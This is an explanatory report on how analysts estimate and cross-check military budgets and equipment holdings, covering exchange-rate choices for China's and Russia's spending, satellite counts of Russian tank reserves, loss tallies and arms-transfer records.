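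PPP rates are based on a basket of civilian prices that leaves out weapons such as missiles. They are a poor guide to the cost of jet engines and advanced chips, whose prices depend on world markets. A country that builds its own weapons is an intermediate case, because it pays its welders local wages but may import the electronics. The IISS paper therefore argues that PPP works better for countries that make more of their own arms.

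### Why SIPRI uses market rates

The spending table in SIPRI (2025) uses current market exchange rates. SIPRI says it chose them because purchasing power parity (PPP) rates are statistical estimates, less reliable than market rates, and reflect the prices of civilian goods and services. Market rates are also available for nearly every country, and anyone can check them.

A military PPP would answer the second objection, but nobody has the data to build a good one for every country, because it requires the unit cost of each kind of military spending and governments are reluctant to share this. Maria Ädel, Andreas Johnson and Tobias Junerfält tried to build one for Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. According to the IISS paper, they converted all equipment at market rates because they could not separate domestically made weapons from imports, and their results depended largely on the prices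 they assumed.

Market exchange rates have a serious drawback because they move for reasons unrelated to military spending. IISS's figures for Russia imply an average of about 90 roubles to the dollar in 2024 and 84 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the roubles Russia spent in 2024 would convert to about $156 billion instead of $146 billion. SIPRI keeps such swings out of its growth rates by calculating them in constant dollars, using one base year's prices and exchange rates. Its percentage changes are therefore a better guide to trends than the difference between two years' current-dollar totals.

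### How Eaglen reached $711 billion

In *China's Hidden Military Spending*, Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, estimated in 2024 that China's military spending in 2022 was worth $711 billion. She started with the official budget of $229 billion and divided it using the proportions in China's 2020 return to the UN. She then adjusted each part for Chinese prices or wages and added items from outside the budget.

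| Item, 2022 | At MER, $ billion | After adjustment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 68 | 293 |
| Training and maintenance | 76 | 121 |
| Equipment | 85 | 135 |
| Official budget | 229 | 549 |
| Items outside the budget | | 162 |
| Total | | 711 |

The $162 billion consists mainly of the People's Armed Police ($45 billion), military research ($45.8 billion), space programmes ($21 billion) and a category that includes payments to former soldiers ($48 billion).

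Eaglen's total exceeds the official budget by $482 billion, and at least two-thirds of that comes from conversion. Soldiers' pay alone accounts for $225 billion. She multiplied pay by 4.31 because American government workers earn on average that many times as much as Chinese ones, according to Business Insider's *China's true military spending in 2022 was likely worth $711 billion* (2024). For the other two categories she used a multiplier of about 1.6, roughly what an economy-wide PPP rate gives.

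Eaglen notes that her total is close to the $700 billion that Senator Dan Sullivan attributed to US intelligence. The match is weak confirmation because, according to Business Insider, she was trying in the report to work out how the government might have reached that number. In a passage of the report quoted in cdrsalamander's blog post *Keeping an Eye on the Long Game*, she calls her figure "only a rough estimate". She thinks it may be too low because China publishes no figures for items such as its maritime militia.

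Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, supplied much of the theory behind the high estimates. *Why military purchasing power parity matters*, his column for the economics site VoxEU, argues that market exchange rates greatly overstate America's real military spending relative to that of China, India and Russia. He favours rates built for military spending over economy-wide purchasing power parity.

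### The $471 billion calculation, line by line

Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham also used several rates, but reached a much lower total of $471 billion for 2024. The appendix to their article, *China Defense Spending Estimate Method* (2024), shows the full calculation. The estimate excludes nuclear warhead material, as well as space and intelligence programmes outside the military budget.

| Item, 2024 | Billion yuan | Yuan per dollar | $ billion at that rate | $ billion at MER (7.20) |
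|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 494.3 | 3.38 | 146.5 | 68.7 |
| Operations and training | 554.4 | 5.14 | 107.8 | 77.0 |
| Equipment | 621.2 | 9.33 | 66.6 | 86.3 |
| **Official budget** | **1,670** | | **321** | **232** |
| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 5.95 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| Defence construction | 5.2 | 2.31 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Extra pensions and family support | 267.2 | 3.38 | 79.2 | 37.1 |
| Extra research and development | 250.5 | 7.20 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
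| Coast guard | 19.3 | 5.95 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| **Total** | **2,396** | | **471** | **333** |

Like Eaglen, they divided the official budget using China's 2020 return to the UN. They built the conversion rates from Chinese military pay and the World Bank's 2017 price survey:

- **Personnel (3.38).** The average of a military wage rate of 2.70 and the World Bank's rate for household consumption, 4.05. The second half covers food, clothing and similar costs.
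- **Operations and training (5.14).** The average of the market rate (7.20, for fuel), the economy-wide PPP rate (4.18, for ammunition and the like) and the consumption rate (4.05, for repairs and shelter).
- **Equipment (9.33).** The World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment.
- **Police and coast guard (5.95).** The average of the three rates above.
- **Construction (2.31).** The World Bank's construction rate.
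- **Research (7.20).** The market rate, because China's best scientists earn close to international salaries.

The equipment rate is surprising because, at 9.33 yuan to the dollar, it makes China's equipment budget worth less than the market rate does. Fravel and colleagues attribute this to tariffs, sanctions, and the cost of installing and mastering foreign technology and developing substitutes at home. But the World Bank's survey covers ordinary machinery, so the rate may not suit warships built in Chinese yards. Fravel and colleagues accept the market rate as a reasonable alternative. Using it for equipment would add about $20 billion, or 4 per cent, to the total.

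### The two charges against the high estimates

Fravel and colleagues' objection to one-sided counting applies to Eaglen. She counts China's coast guard, paramilitary police and payments to former soldiers, then compares the result with a US defence budget of $742 billion. That makes China's spending 96 per cent of America's. The objection also applies to a 2020 paper by Frederico Bartels of the Heritage Foundation, also a conservative think tank. He removed research from the US budget but used an estimate for China that included extra research.

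Their own US total for 2024 has the following parts:

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 846 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 369 |
| Coast Guard | 14 |
| Total | 1,229 |
| Total with the whole Department of Homeland Security ($104 billion) in place of the Coast Guard | 1,319 |

China's $471 billion is 38 per cent of the smaller US total and 36 per cent of the larger, which includes the Department of Homeland Security. The smaller total is the safer comparison because that department also handles immigration and disaster relief. The result does not depend on including the large US veterans' budget. Without the extra items on either side, China's official budget, converted at the same rates, is $321 billion, still 38 per cent of the Pentagon's. Adding the extra items only to China's budget would raise the proportion to 56 per cent.

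They also argue that the high estimates apply PPP where it is inappropriate. An economy-wide rate assumes that fighter jets are cheaper by the same proportion as rice and T-shirts. Using such a rate raises Eaglen's equipment figure from $85 billion to $135 billion, whereas the World Bank's machinery rate would have reduced it.

Fravel and colleagues also think the high estimates exaggerate how cheap Chinese soldiers are. Robertson's 2019 study used economy-wide data on wages and skills to derive an exchange rate for military wages of 1.2 yuan to the dollar. Fravel and colleagues compared actual pay. A US Army sergeant with up to two years in the rank earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese equivalent earns about 7,300 yuan, which gives a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar.

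The next table applies the competing rates to the same 494.3 billion yuan of personnel spending.

| Basis for the rate | Yuan per dollar | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Market rate | 7.20 | 69 |
| Fravel and colleagues, wages and consumption | 3.38 | 146 |
| Fravel and colleagues, wages only | 2.70 | 183 |
| Cost per service member, from the IISS paper's 2019 data | 2.2 | 225 |
| Eaglen's ratio of 4.31 | 1.67 | 296 |
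| Robertson's 2019 wage rate | 1.2 | 412 |

Applying Robertson's 2019 rate only to the personnel line would raise the total from $471 billion to about $737 billion, so the rate used for soldiers' pay can turn the low estimate into a high one.

### Does higher pay buy better soldiers?

PPP is meant to compare equivalent goods and services, but Fravel and colleagues doubt that a Chinese conscript serving two years is equivalent to an American professional. They note that the average American worker produces 4.7 times as much as the average Chinese worker after adjusting for prices. On this view, high American pay buys better soldiers, and valuing Chinese soldiers at American wages overstates what China gets.

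Robertson had already answered this objection. The IISS paper sets out his view that the US military pays more mainly because it recruits in a high-wage economy, while Chinese workers with identical skills earn far less. This better explains most of the pay difference. American barbers also earn more than Chinese barbers without giving better haircuts, so output per worker across the economy is a poor guide to soldiers' productivity.

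Fravel and colleagues have the better evidence on the size of the difference, because they used military pay scales instead of proxies. Their pay comparison covers only one rank, but the cost per service member in the IISS paper also points to a rate above 2 yuan. Both suggest that Eaglen's ratio and Robertson's 2019 rate were too extreme.

The highest totals also call for caution because they price China's whole force at American wages. China employs many soldiers partly because they are cheap, and it would probably employ fewer if it had to pay those wages. The totals therefore include spending that China would probably not have chosen.

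Eaglen concedes that PPP rates come from the general economy rather than the defence industry, but says research has shown they can work for military personnel and hardware. She also argues that China's money goes further because China concentrates on its own region while the United States has commitments around the world. That may well matter in a war over Taiwan, but it has no bearing on the exchange rate. Neither point addresses the criticism about counting items for one country only.

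### Where the estimates stand now

Robertson's estimates have moved closer to those of his critics. Fravel and colleagues note that he revised his assumptions in 2022 and 2023, and that these downward revisions received less attention than his 2019 work. In a later paper, Robertson finds that China's real defence spending in 2021 was 60 per cent higher than market-rate estimates and equal to 59 per cent of the US defence budget. Fravel and colleagues' total for China is about 40 per cent higher than it would be at the market rate. Much of the remaining disagreement probably concerns the US side of the comparison, since their $471 billion total is 56 per cent of the Pentagon's budget alone.

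In August 2024 Fravel and colleagues repeated their calculation with the World Bank's 2021 price survey and got $474 billion. The new data made Chinese labour and construction look slightly cheaper and equipment more expensive, at 9.92 yuan to the dollar, and the changes almost cancelled out. *China's Defense Spending* (2024), their commentary on the new figure, suggests that the market exchange rate may be the best choice after all, because it reflects the cost of advanced weapons and is less prone to error.

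The Lowy Institute's *Solving the puzzle of China's defence spending* adopts the $474 billion figure. CSIS also reports the study but cautions that Beijing publishes no detailed prices for military goods, so nobody can be sure what belongs in the basket. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think* still cites Senator Sullivan for the higher number, alongside a Pentagon-based range of $330–450 billion. Robertson continues to publish military PPP figures, most recently in May 2026, and The Economist uses his method in its annual comparisons, according to *European countries catching up to US on military spend*, a release from his university, UWA.

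### Russia against Europe in 2024

In February 2025, news outlets reported that Russia was outspending the rest of Europe. The Moscow Times' *Russia's 2024 Military Spending Surpassed EU, UK Combined in PPP Terms* (2025) gave IISS's figures as $462 billion for Russia and $457 billion for the EU and Britain. Breaking Defense's *Russia overtakes all of Europe on defense spending in key metric* (2025) made the same comparison.

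The numbers match those in IISS's The Military Balance, which put Russia's spending at $145.9 billion at MER and $461.6 billion at PPP, and Europe's at 18.6 per cent of a world total of $2.46 trillion, or about $458 billion. Its "Europe" also includes countries outside both the EU and Britain. But the European figure is at MER, so comparing it with Russia's PPP figure values a Russian soldier at something like American prices and a Polish soldier at the market rate, although Polish wages are also well below American ones.

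Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish military analyst, made this criticism in the Odessa Journal while warning against underestimating Russia. *Nel 2024 la spesa militare europea eccedeva quella russa del 58%*, a paper from Osservatorio CPI, an Italian research group on public finances, reports that European military spending exceeded Russia's by 58 per cent in 2024. Applied to IISS's PPP figure for Russia, that implies about $730 billion for Europe. At market rates Europe spent about three times as much as Russia, so PPP narrows Europe's lead considerably but does not reverse it.

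IISS had warned under its own chart that the PPP figures "should not be used in comparison with other international data". The chart values China's defence budget at $476.7 billion at PPP, which is close to Fravel and colleagues' $471 billion but does not confirm it, because the two figures cover different spending and use different conversion rates. IISS converted only the budget, at about twice its market-rate value, while Fravel and colleagues converted a much wider total at rates that raised its dollar value by a smaller proportion.

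There is still a good case for using PPP for Russia because it makes most of its own weapons, as an article on the defence website War on the Rocks points out. But a comparison with Ukraine has to use PPP for both countries. According to the IISS paper, Russia's budget was about 11 times Ukraine's at market rates but only six to seven times at military PPP, because Ukrainian wages were even lower than Russian ones.

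### Compare in the national currency first

The safest way to check a declaration is to compare it with the independent estimate in the country's own currency before looking at any dollar figure. China's official budget for 2024 was 1,670 billion yuan and Fravel and colleagues' full estimate was 2,396 billion, a gap of 43 per cent. In dollars, their estimate is $471 billion and the official figure is $232 billion, a gap of 103 per cent, and the additional 60 percentage points come entirely from the difference in exchange rates.

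Converting the same figure at different rates can create an apparent gap. For example, 1,670 billion yuan is $232 billion at the market rate and $321 billion at Fravel and colleagues' rates, which is 38 per cent more even though no money is missing. Dollars are needed only for comparing countries, and then both countries' figures should use the same kind of rate.

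## Counting weapons and troops from open sources

An analyst can compare two counts of tanks without choosing an exchange rate, but most governments do not declare how many tanks they have, even to the UN Register. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on IISS's yearly survey, The Military Balance.

### How IISS compiles a country's entry

IISS asks the government of every country it lists to cooperate, and many do, according to the foreword of *The Military Balance 2007*. Its staff combine the replies with official papers, data that states release under treaties, procurement records, imagery and advice from outside specialists. For the war in Ukraine, IISS has also used battlefield imagery and leaked data, according to SOFX, a defence news site. When IISS lacks accurate data, it prints its best estimate and marks some of these figures with the Greek letter epsilon.

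IISS may count old equipment that it thinks a country could still deploy, so a total can include tanks that have not moved for decades. It also reassesses old evidence. If a country's entry falls from 1,000 tanks in one edition to 700 in the next, the army may have scrapped 300 tanks that year, or IISS may have learned that they disappeared long ago. In the foreword, IISS therefore advises caution in building a time series from successive editions.

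### The stock equation

Nobody can recount every army every year. Between direct counts, analysts can update an old figure with a simple sum:

Holdings this year = holdings last year + deliveries − losses − retirements

Suppose an army starts with 1,000 tanks. Each year it receives 30, loses 5 in accidents and retires 45, so its fleet shrinks by 20. In the first year it also scraps 200 old tanks at a remote depot without outside analysts noticing.

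| Year | Analysts' estimate | True number | Error as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 980 | 780 | 26% |
| 5 | 900 | 700 | 29% |
| 10 | 800 | 600 | 33% |

The analysts record every later change correctly, but their estimate stays 200 tanks too high until somebody counts the fleet again. The percentage error grows as the fleet shrinks.

Such mistakes probably make estimates too high more often than too low. Armies show new tanks at parades, and contracts and export reports record many deliveries, while scrapping attracts much less attention.

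In wartime, analysts also have to separate tanks in service from tanks in storage. If a factory refurbishes a stored tank and sends it to a regiment, total holdings stay the same. An analyst who treats the refurbished tank as a new delivery, without subtracting it from storage, counts it twice.

### How definitions change a count

Two accurate counts of an army's tanks can differ because they use different definitions. The UN Register's battle tank category covers vehicles that weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and have a gun of at least 75 millimetres. Recent editions of The Military Balance set the threshold for a main battle tank at 25 tonnes and list lighter vehicles separately. An army with 400 tanks of 45 tonnes and 150 of 20 tonnes would therefore declare 550 battle tanks to the UN, while IISS would list 400 main battle tanks and 150 light ones. The declaration would be 38 per cent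 higher than the IISS figure for main battle tanks.

Warship counts have the same problem with displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. China's navy calls its Type 055, which displaces more than 10,000 tonnes, a destroyer. IISS classifies large warships partly by displacement and lists the Type 055 as a cruiser, so it counts fewer Chinese destroyers than the navy does. The UN Register includes warships of 500 tonnes or more, and smaller vessels only if they carry certain missiles or torpedoes. A country could buy 20 unarmed 300-tonne patrol boats without having to report them under that category.

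Counts also depend on which parts of the armed forces they cover. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses*, citing IISS's 2021 edition, gives a range of 2,800 to 3,330 for Russia's operational tanks at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The lower number may cover only the army, while the higher one may also include tanks belonging to the marines and airborne troops.

### Russia's tanks on paper

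Russia's tanks are a good test of these methods because outsiders have several kinds of evidence about them but very little information from the Russian government. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe required Russia to tell other members how many tanks it kept west of the Urals, until Russia suspended its participation in 2007.

Before the invasion, high estimates of the total depended heavily on old records. An opinion article in the Kyiv Independent attributes to IISS a 2022 estimate of as many as 17,500 tanks:

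| Model | Number |
|---|---|
| T-90 | 200 |
| T-80 | 3,000 |
| T-72 | 7,000 |
| T-64 | 2,000 |
| T-62 | 2,500 |
| T-55 | 2,800 |

The article calls these numbers very inaccurate because they came from estimates of how many tanks the Soviet Union had built. This is a very large example of the scrapping error from the stock equation. An analyst who starts with Soviet production and misses decades of scrapping, rust and removal of parts will count thousands of tanks that no longer work or no longer exist.

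In its 2023 edition, IISS listed about 1,800 Russian tanks in service and 5,000 in storage, according to Euromaidan Press (2023). Together, these were more than 10,000 below the old total of 17,500. Combat can explain only a small part of that fall, since IISS estimated Russian losses at the time at 2,000 to 2,300 tanks. According to the Kyiv Independent, the newer figure left out models older than the T-62, which would account for the 2,800 T-55s. Most of the remaining fall probably came from a reassessment of what was in the depots.

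According to another Kyiv Independent article, nobody knew how many of the tanks on paper could run again, probably not even Russia, and the only way to check was to count the vehicles at the bases.

### Counting tanks from space

Russia keeps much of its reserve armour in long rows in the open, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Analysts find the storage bases, count the vehicles in each row and compare images from different dates. They identify models by visible features such as shape and camouflage. The Ukrainian Military Center used free images from Google Maps to examine 19 storage sites, mostly east of the Urals. RUSI's *The Impact of Sanctions and Alliances on Russian Military Capabilities* used images bought from the satellite company Maxar. *How Much More Can Russia Fight?* (Koizumi, 2022) applied the method to spare equipment in Russia's Eastern Military District nine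 months into the war in Ukraine.

The most detailed recent counts are by Jompy, a pseudonymous independent analyst. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has drained 72% of its Cold War tank reserve* (2026) reports that Jompy counted 2,088 tanks at nine bases in June 2026, compared with 7,342 at all 22 storage facilities before the invasion. The table also includes a December 2024 figure from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which cited satellite assessments that 47 per cent of Russia's pre-war tank reserve remained.

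| Date | Tanks in storage | Share of pre-war number |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 7,342 | 100% |
| December 2024 | about 3,450 | 47% |
| October 2025 | 2,478 | 34% |
| June 2026 | 2,088 | 28% |

(The December 2024 number assumes that the 47 per cent refers to the same pre-war total.)

On these figures, the stock fell by almost 100 tanks a month between December 2024 and October 2025, but by only about 50 a month over the next eight months. Russia may have needed fewer tanks, or it may have been running short of ones worth repairing.

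IISS's latest figure is very similar. The 2026 edition of The Military Balance lists about 2,100 Russian tanks in storage, according to *Russia built 1.3 times more tanks than the US* (2026) on the Russian news site www1.ru. The match is encouraging, but it would be weak confirmation if IISS used the same satellite images or the independent analysts' counts.

### What the images cannot show

A satellite photograph shows a tank's outline but not its engine, so an analyst has to judge its condition from indirect signs. Jompy considered only about 851 of the 2,088 tanks realistic candidates for restoration. They included roughly 150 T-72As and 100 T-54s and T-55s, models that date from the early cold war. The other 1,237 included:

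- about 440 T-64s, a Ukrainian-designed model that the Russian army does not operate
- 250 early T-72s at one base that Russia had not selected for repair
- roughly 200 T-62s that had not moved for more than two years
- tanks that Russia had stripped for parts

These inferences are reasonable, but two of them are about what Russia will choose to do. If Russia decided to repair the 250 early T-72s after all, the usable reserve would rise by 29 per cent without any more tanks arriving.

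The result also depends on the standard the analyst sets. Litnarovych's *From 7,342 to 92* reports that in October 2025 the same analyst found only 92 stored tanks in decent condition. The June 2026 figure of 851 is for tanks that a factory could plausibly restore. Comparing the two figures could wrongly suggest that the reserve had grown ninefold, although the total had fallen by 390.

Satellite images don't show tanks inside sheds and workshops. A shed's size limits how many it could hold, but the shed may be full or empty. Changes over time are also uncertain, because a tank that disappears from a row may have gone to the front, to a factory, to a scrapyard or into a nearby shed.

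Analysts sometimes use such disappearances to estimate factory output. About 253 T-80s stood at the Omsktransmash tank plant in early 2026, and three months later there were 203, according to The Lowdown Blog (2026). Jompy inferred that the plant was producing about 15 modernised T-80s a month and had enough old tanks for roughly another year. The drop of 50 is nearly 17 a month, but treating that as the plant's output assumes that every missing tank was modernised and no others arrived. If 10 old tanks a month had come in from other depots, the plant would have used about 27 a month. If 5 a month had gone for spare parts, its output would have been about 12.

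### Depots that are filling up again

While the old Soviet stock has shrunk, Russia has begun to put newer vehicles into storage. Militarnyi's *Russia Replenishes Stockpiles With New and Refurbished Armored Vehicles and Artillery* (October 2026) listed several bases that were receiving equipment. The T-90M, Russia's most modern tank in regular production, had appeared at the 22nd storage base, and new self-propelled guns were accumulating at a base near the Finnish border.

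The largest reported change is at the 349th base in the Altai region of Siberia. InternetUA's *Росія накопичує танки та бронетехніку поблизу кордонів НАТО* (2026) put deliveries there at up to 78 tanks and more than 100 infantry fighting vehicles. It said the total had probably grown by several hundred more, but the images were too poor to identify everything. By 6 December, about 300 tanks and infantry fighting vehicles were visible, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Replenishes Military Equipment Stocks* (2026).

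Militarnyi describes the base as almost empty in August 2024, yet the 250 early T-72s that Jompy dismissed in June 2026 were at the same base. The two accounts are consistent only if "almost empty" excludes vehicles that nobody expected to use, so it matters whether the 300 includes any of these old tanks.

The origin of the new arrivals matters even more for the stock equation. Militarnyi notes that the tanks and infantry fighting vehicles at the 349th base could have come from repair factories or from other depots. If 78 tanks arrived from another depot, Russia's total did not change. If they came from a repair factory, the total is the same but more of the tanks work. Only newly built tanks would add 78 to the total. An image of the receiving base looks the same in each case, so analysts need images of the other depots and evidence from the factories.

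An arsenal near Irkutsk held three types of rocket launcher before the war and was half empty by autumn 2024. It is now filling up, but analysts cannot tell what type of equipment is arriving.

### Losses that somebody photographed

Losses are the other large unknown in estimating wartime stocks. Oryx, a group of volunteer researchers, maintains a public list of equipment lost in Ukraine. Oryx (2022) includes a vehicle only if a photograph or video shows it, tries to remove duplicates, and omits equipment whose origin it cannot establish. If one side captures a tank and later loses it, Oryx counts it only as a loss for the original owner.

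Oryx's list of confirmed Russian losses in Ukraine included 4,390 tanks when The Insider published *OSINT project Oryx puts Russia’s confirmed losses in Ukraine at 4,390 tanks*. The list had reached the maximum size for a post on Blogger, which hosts it, so the team made room by cutting data from the links to its evidence. Jakub Janovsky, a contributor, said this could make old entries harder for researchers to check.

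Oryx's number is normally a minimum, because nobody photographs every loss. However, a vehicle on the list may not be destroyed. An earlier version with 3,970 tanks broke them down as follows:

| Status | Tanks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 2,892 | 73% |
| Captured | 533 | 13% |
| Abandoned | 386 | 10% |
| Damaged | 159 | 4% |

A captured tank is a loss to Russia even if it still works. Russia may have recovered some of the abandoned tanks and repaired some of the damaged ones, and these would not be permanent losses. If Russia had returned half of the abandoned and damaged tanks to service, confirmed losses would fall by about 270, or 7 per cent.

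IISS adds an allowance for losses that nobody photographed. In February 2023, Henry Boyd of IISS put the minimum at about 1,700 tanks lost and suspected that the true number was 20 to 40 per cent higher, according to Euromaidan Press. Two years later, IISS put the total at 4,400, including 1,400 in the previous year, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Oryx's count was 4,030 on 1 June 2025, according to the U.S. Army article, so the IISS total from several months earlier was already at least 9 per cent higher.

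Oryx's total has since reached about 4,400 as well. Comparing the two figures directly could be misleading because IISS's is for early 2025 and Oryx's is for 2026, after at least another year of fighting.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) puts Russian losses at 12,507 tanks, 2.8 times Oryx's 4,390. The ministry describes its figure as an estimate. Ukraine is reporting on its enemy's forces, so this is not a declaration in the usual sense, but it is still a government figure that outsiders can test.

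### Testing the figures against each other

Readers can use the stock equation to check whether Russia ever had enough tanks to lose 12,507. Euromaidan Press gives most of the inputs: about 3,000 tanks in service before the invasion, according to IISS; 7,342 in storage, according to Jompy; and production of roughly 250 new T-90Ms a year, according to leaked factory documents. IISS's 2026 figure for tanks in service is about 3,460.

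| Item | Tanks |
|---|---|
| In service, February 2022 | 3,000 |
| In storage, February 2022 | 7,342 |
| New T-90Ms to November 2026 (250 a year) | about 1,190 |
| **Total available during the war** | **about 11,530** |
| Still in storage, June 2026 | −2,088 |
| In service, IISS 2026 edition | −3,460 |
| **Left for losses and scrapping** | **about 5,980** |

Ukraine's figure of 12,507 Russian tanks lost exceeds the total available, including every tank in Russia's army and depots, by almost 1,000, yet Russia still has thousands. Tanks hidden in sheds before the war could raise the total, but it would take about 6,500 of them to account for both the claimed losses and the tanks Russia still has. That is almost as many as the satellite analysts counted at all the depots.

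The most likely explanation is that Ukraine's number includes tanks that Russia repaired and sent back to the front, tanks that several units each reported hitting, and some mistaken claims. Including repaired tanks would not make the number wrong as a count of successful attacks, but subtracting that number from Russia's holdings would understate how many tanks Russia has left.

The remaining 5,980 is much closer to the other evidence. Adding Boyd's 20 to 40 per cent to Oryx's 4,390 gives about 5,270 to 6,150. The agreement is only rough because the inputs have different dates, T-90M production was probably lower early in the war, and the 5,980 includes tanks that Russia scrapped, stripped for parts or left waiting at repair plants. Still, a true loss of 5,000 to 6,000 tanks would fit the evidence from depots, factories and photographs, whereas 12,507 would not.

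IISS's own figures are less consistent. Its 2023 edition listed 6,800 Russian tanks, including those in storage. Three years of T-90M production at 250 a year would add 750. IISS's loss estimates imply that Russia lost 2,100 to 2,400 tanks between early 2023 and early 2025, and Oryx's list suggests it lost at least another 400 over the following year. That would leave roughly 4,750 to 5,050, but the 2026 edition lists about 5,560. Either IISS has overestimated losses or its 2023 figure for storage was too low. The second seems more likely, because Jompy counted 7,342 tanks in storage before the war, and Russia would have had to remove more than 2,000 for refurbishment in the first year to reach IISS's figure of 5,000.

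### A forecast and what happened to it

In February 2025 Bastian Giegerich, the head of IISS, said that Russia would not have enough tanks for effective offensives beyond early 2026 if its tempo and losses stayed at 2024 levels (European Security & Defence, 2025). A year later IISS listed about 3,460 Russian tanks in service, nearly twice as many as in early 2023 and more than before the invasion.

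The forecast depended on conditions that did not hold. Russia switched to infantry-led attacks in 2025 to protect its tanks from drones, and Euromaidan Press puts recent losses at roughly one tank a day. Its figure for 2024, dozens a day, is far too high if IISS's estimate of 1,400 for the year, or about four a day, is right. Ukraine's ministry claimed that Russia lost 14 tanks on 24 November 2026.

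Even in 2024, Russia's active fleet was probably not shrinking. According to the Institute for the Study of War, IISS estimated that Russia built or refurbished more than 1,500 tanks that year, slightly more than the 1,400 it lost. Giegerich's concern was that Russia could not keep replacing losses from a finite reserve. The satellite counts support him, but Russia needed far fewer replacements once its tank losses fell.

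Tanks counted in the same total can also differ greatly in quality. IISS's count of 3,460 Russian tanks includes more than 600 T-90Ms, about 470 modernised T-72s and 350 modernised T-80s, according to www1.ru's *Number of T-90M "Proryv" Tanks in Russian Service Named* (2026). Together these make up roughly 1,420 tanks, or 41 per cent of the fleet. By number alone, North Korea's force of 3,500 tanks would be slightly larger than Russia's and a third larger than America's force of about 2,640.

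### Why troops are harder to count

Satellite images are much less useful for counting soldiers than for counting weapons stored in the open for years. Outside analysts can instead list an army's units and multiply them by their usual strength. An army with 20 brigades, each with an official strength of 4,000, would have 80,000 soldiers if every brigade were full. If the brigades are on average only 70 per cent full, the true number is 56,000. Analysts can often identify the brigades from badges, ceremonies and news reports, but governments tend to keep secret how full they are.

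According to ThePrint, IISS said in February 2025 that many Ukrainian ground units were under strength. Multiplying the number of Ukrainian brigades by their official size would therefore have overstated the army's size.

The stock equation also works for troops, but troop losses are harder to define than tank losses. Ukraine's ministry puts Russia's personnel losses at approximately 1,643,580 by 25 November 2026. If that includes wounded soldiers who later returned to duty, subtracting the full figure from Russia's forces would remove many people who are still serving. Troop estimates are also uncertain because counts may differ in whether they include conscripts, reservists or armed police.

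### Checking deliveries against other countries' records

The exporter and importer of a weapon can each report the same delivery to the UN Register. SIPRI records the deal separately in its Arms Transfers Database, which covers major weapons since 1950 and lists the supplier, recipient, weapon type, and numbers ordered and delivered.

SIPRI also publishes a measure of volume, because adding ten fighter jets to ten missiles would be meaningless. It gives each weapon a value based on the production cost of comparable weapons. Used weapons normally count for 40 per cent of the value of new ones, or 66 per cent after a major refurbishment. If a new tank were worth 3 units, 50 new tanks would count as 150 units and 50 used ones as 60. These units do not measure what the buyer paid, so an analyst cannot compare them with a procurement budget. For the stock equation, the numbers of weapons delivered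 are more useful.

The two UN returns often need some adjustment before an analyst can compare them. Suppose a country sells 40 tanks to a neighbour:

| Record | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter's return | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Importer's return | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The exporter counts the tanks when they leave its factory, but the importer does not count them until its army accepts them. Their records for 2024 differ by 15 tanks, but their totals over two years agree. States can define for themselves when a transfer takes place, so such differences are not necessarily errors.

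The two governments may also classify the same vehicle differently, one reporting it as a tank and the other as an armoured combat vehicle. The UN form does not require states to name the model, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether two entries refer to the same deal. SIPRI also covers equipment that the register leaves out, such as radars and many transport aircraft. A country can therefore have more imports in SIPRI's database than in its UN return without having concealed anything.

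More often, one of the two returns is missing. UNODA estimates that the register captures around 90 per cent of the arms trade, but only 39 per cent of UN members took part in 2025. If those states received 39 per cent of the world's arms imports, both exporter and importer would have reported only about 35 per cent of the trade (0.90 × 0.39), and analysts would have one return or none for the rest.

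SIPRI's database can fill many of these gaps. But SIPRI uses the UN returns among its sources, so an entry that matches an exporter's return may have come from that return. A match is more informative when SIPRI also has a contract, a company report or photographs of the weapons in the importer's possession.

Two governments can also agree on a false account. In September 2008 Somali pirates seized the *Faina*, a cargo ship carrying 33 T-72 tanks from Ukraine to the Kenyan port of Mombasa. Kenya said the tanks were for its own army, and Ukraine also named Kenya as the buyer. In 2009 the defence publisher Jane's used satellite images to trace T-72s from Kenya to Southern Sudan, which was preparing for a vote on independence. American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 indicated that the *Faina*'s tanks were for Southern Sudan's government.

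An analyst who relied on the Ukrainian and Kenyan governments' accounts would have added 33 tanks to Kenya's holdings and none to Southern Sudan's. Comparing the two accounts would not have revealed the mistake, because the number of tanks and the exporter were correct. Finding it required evidence of where the tanks went after they reached Mombasa.

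## Testing estimates against figures disclosed later

Outsiders can check an estimate only when a better figure appears, which is rare for military data. Most of the useful cases come from the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union released figures it had hidden for decades. A few more come from US disclosures of the size of its nuclear stockpile. Estimates of tanks and warheads were fairly close to the figures disclosed later. Analysts still disagree about which estimate of Soviet military spending was right, because many of them did not believe the disclosed figure.

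### The Soviet defence budget before 1989

In the 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet Union declared a defence budget of 17 to 18 billion roubles every year. The figure for 1980 was 17.1 billion, or 2.8 per cent of gross national product (GNP), according to *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003). Because the economy was growing while the declared budget barely changed, defence appeared to take a shrinking share of GNP.

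Two former officials, Iurii Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, later explained that the Soviet government recorded weapons purchases and military research as spending on the national economy, so the defence line covered little more than the running costs of the forces. The government wanted a low figure because it kept proposing that both sides cut their military budgets. Stalin's government had done much the same during the Geneva disarmament talks of the early 1930s. By 1932 it was hiding two-thirds of its defence spending under civilian headings, according to an article from the Hoover Institution.

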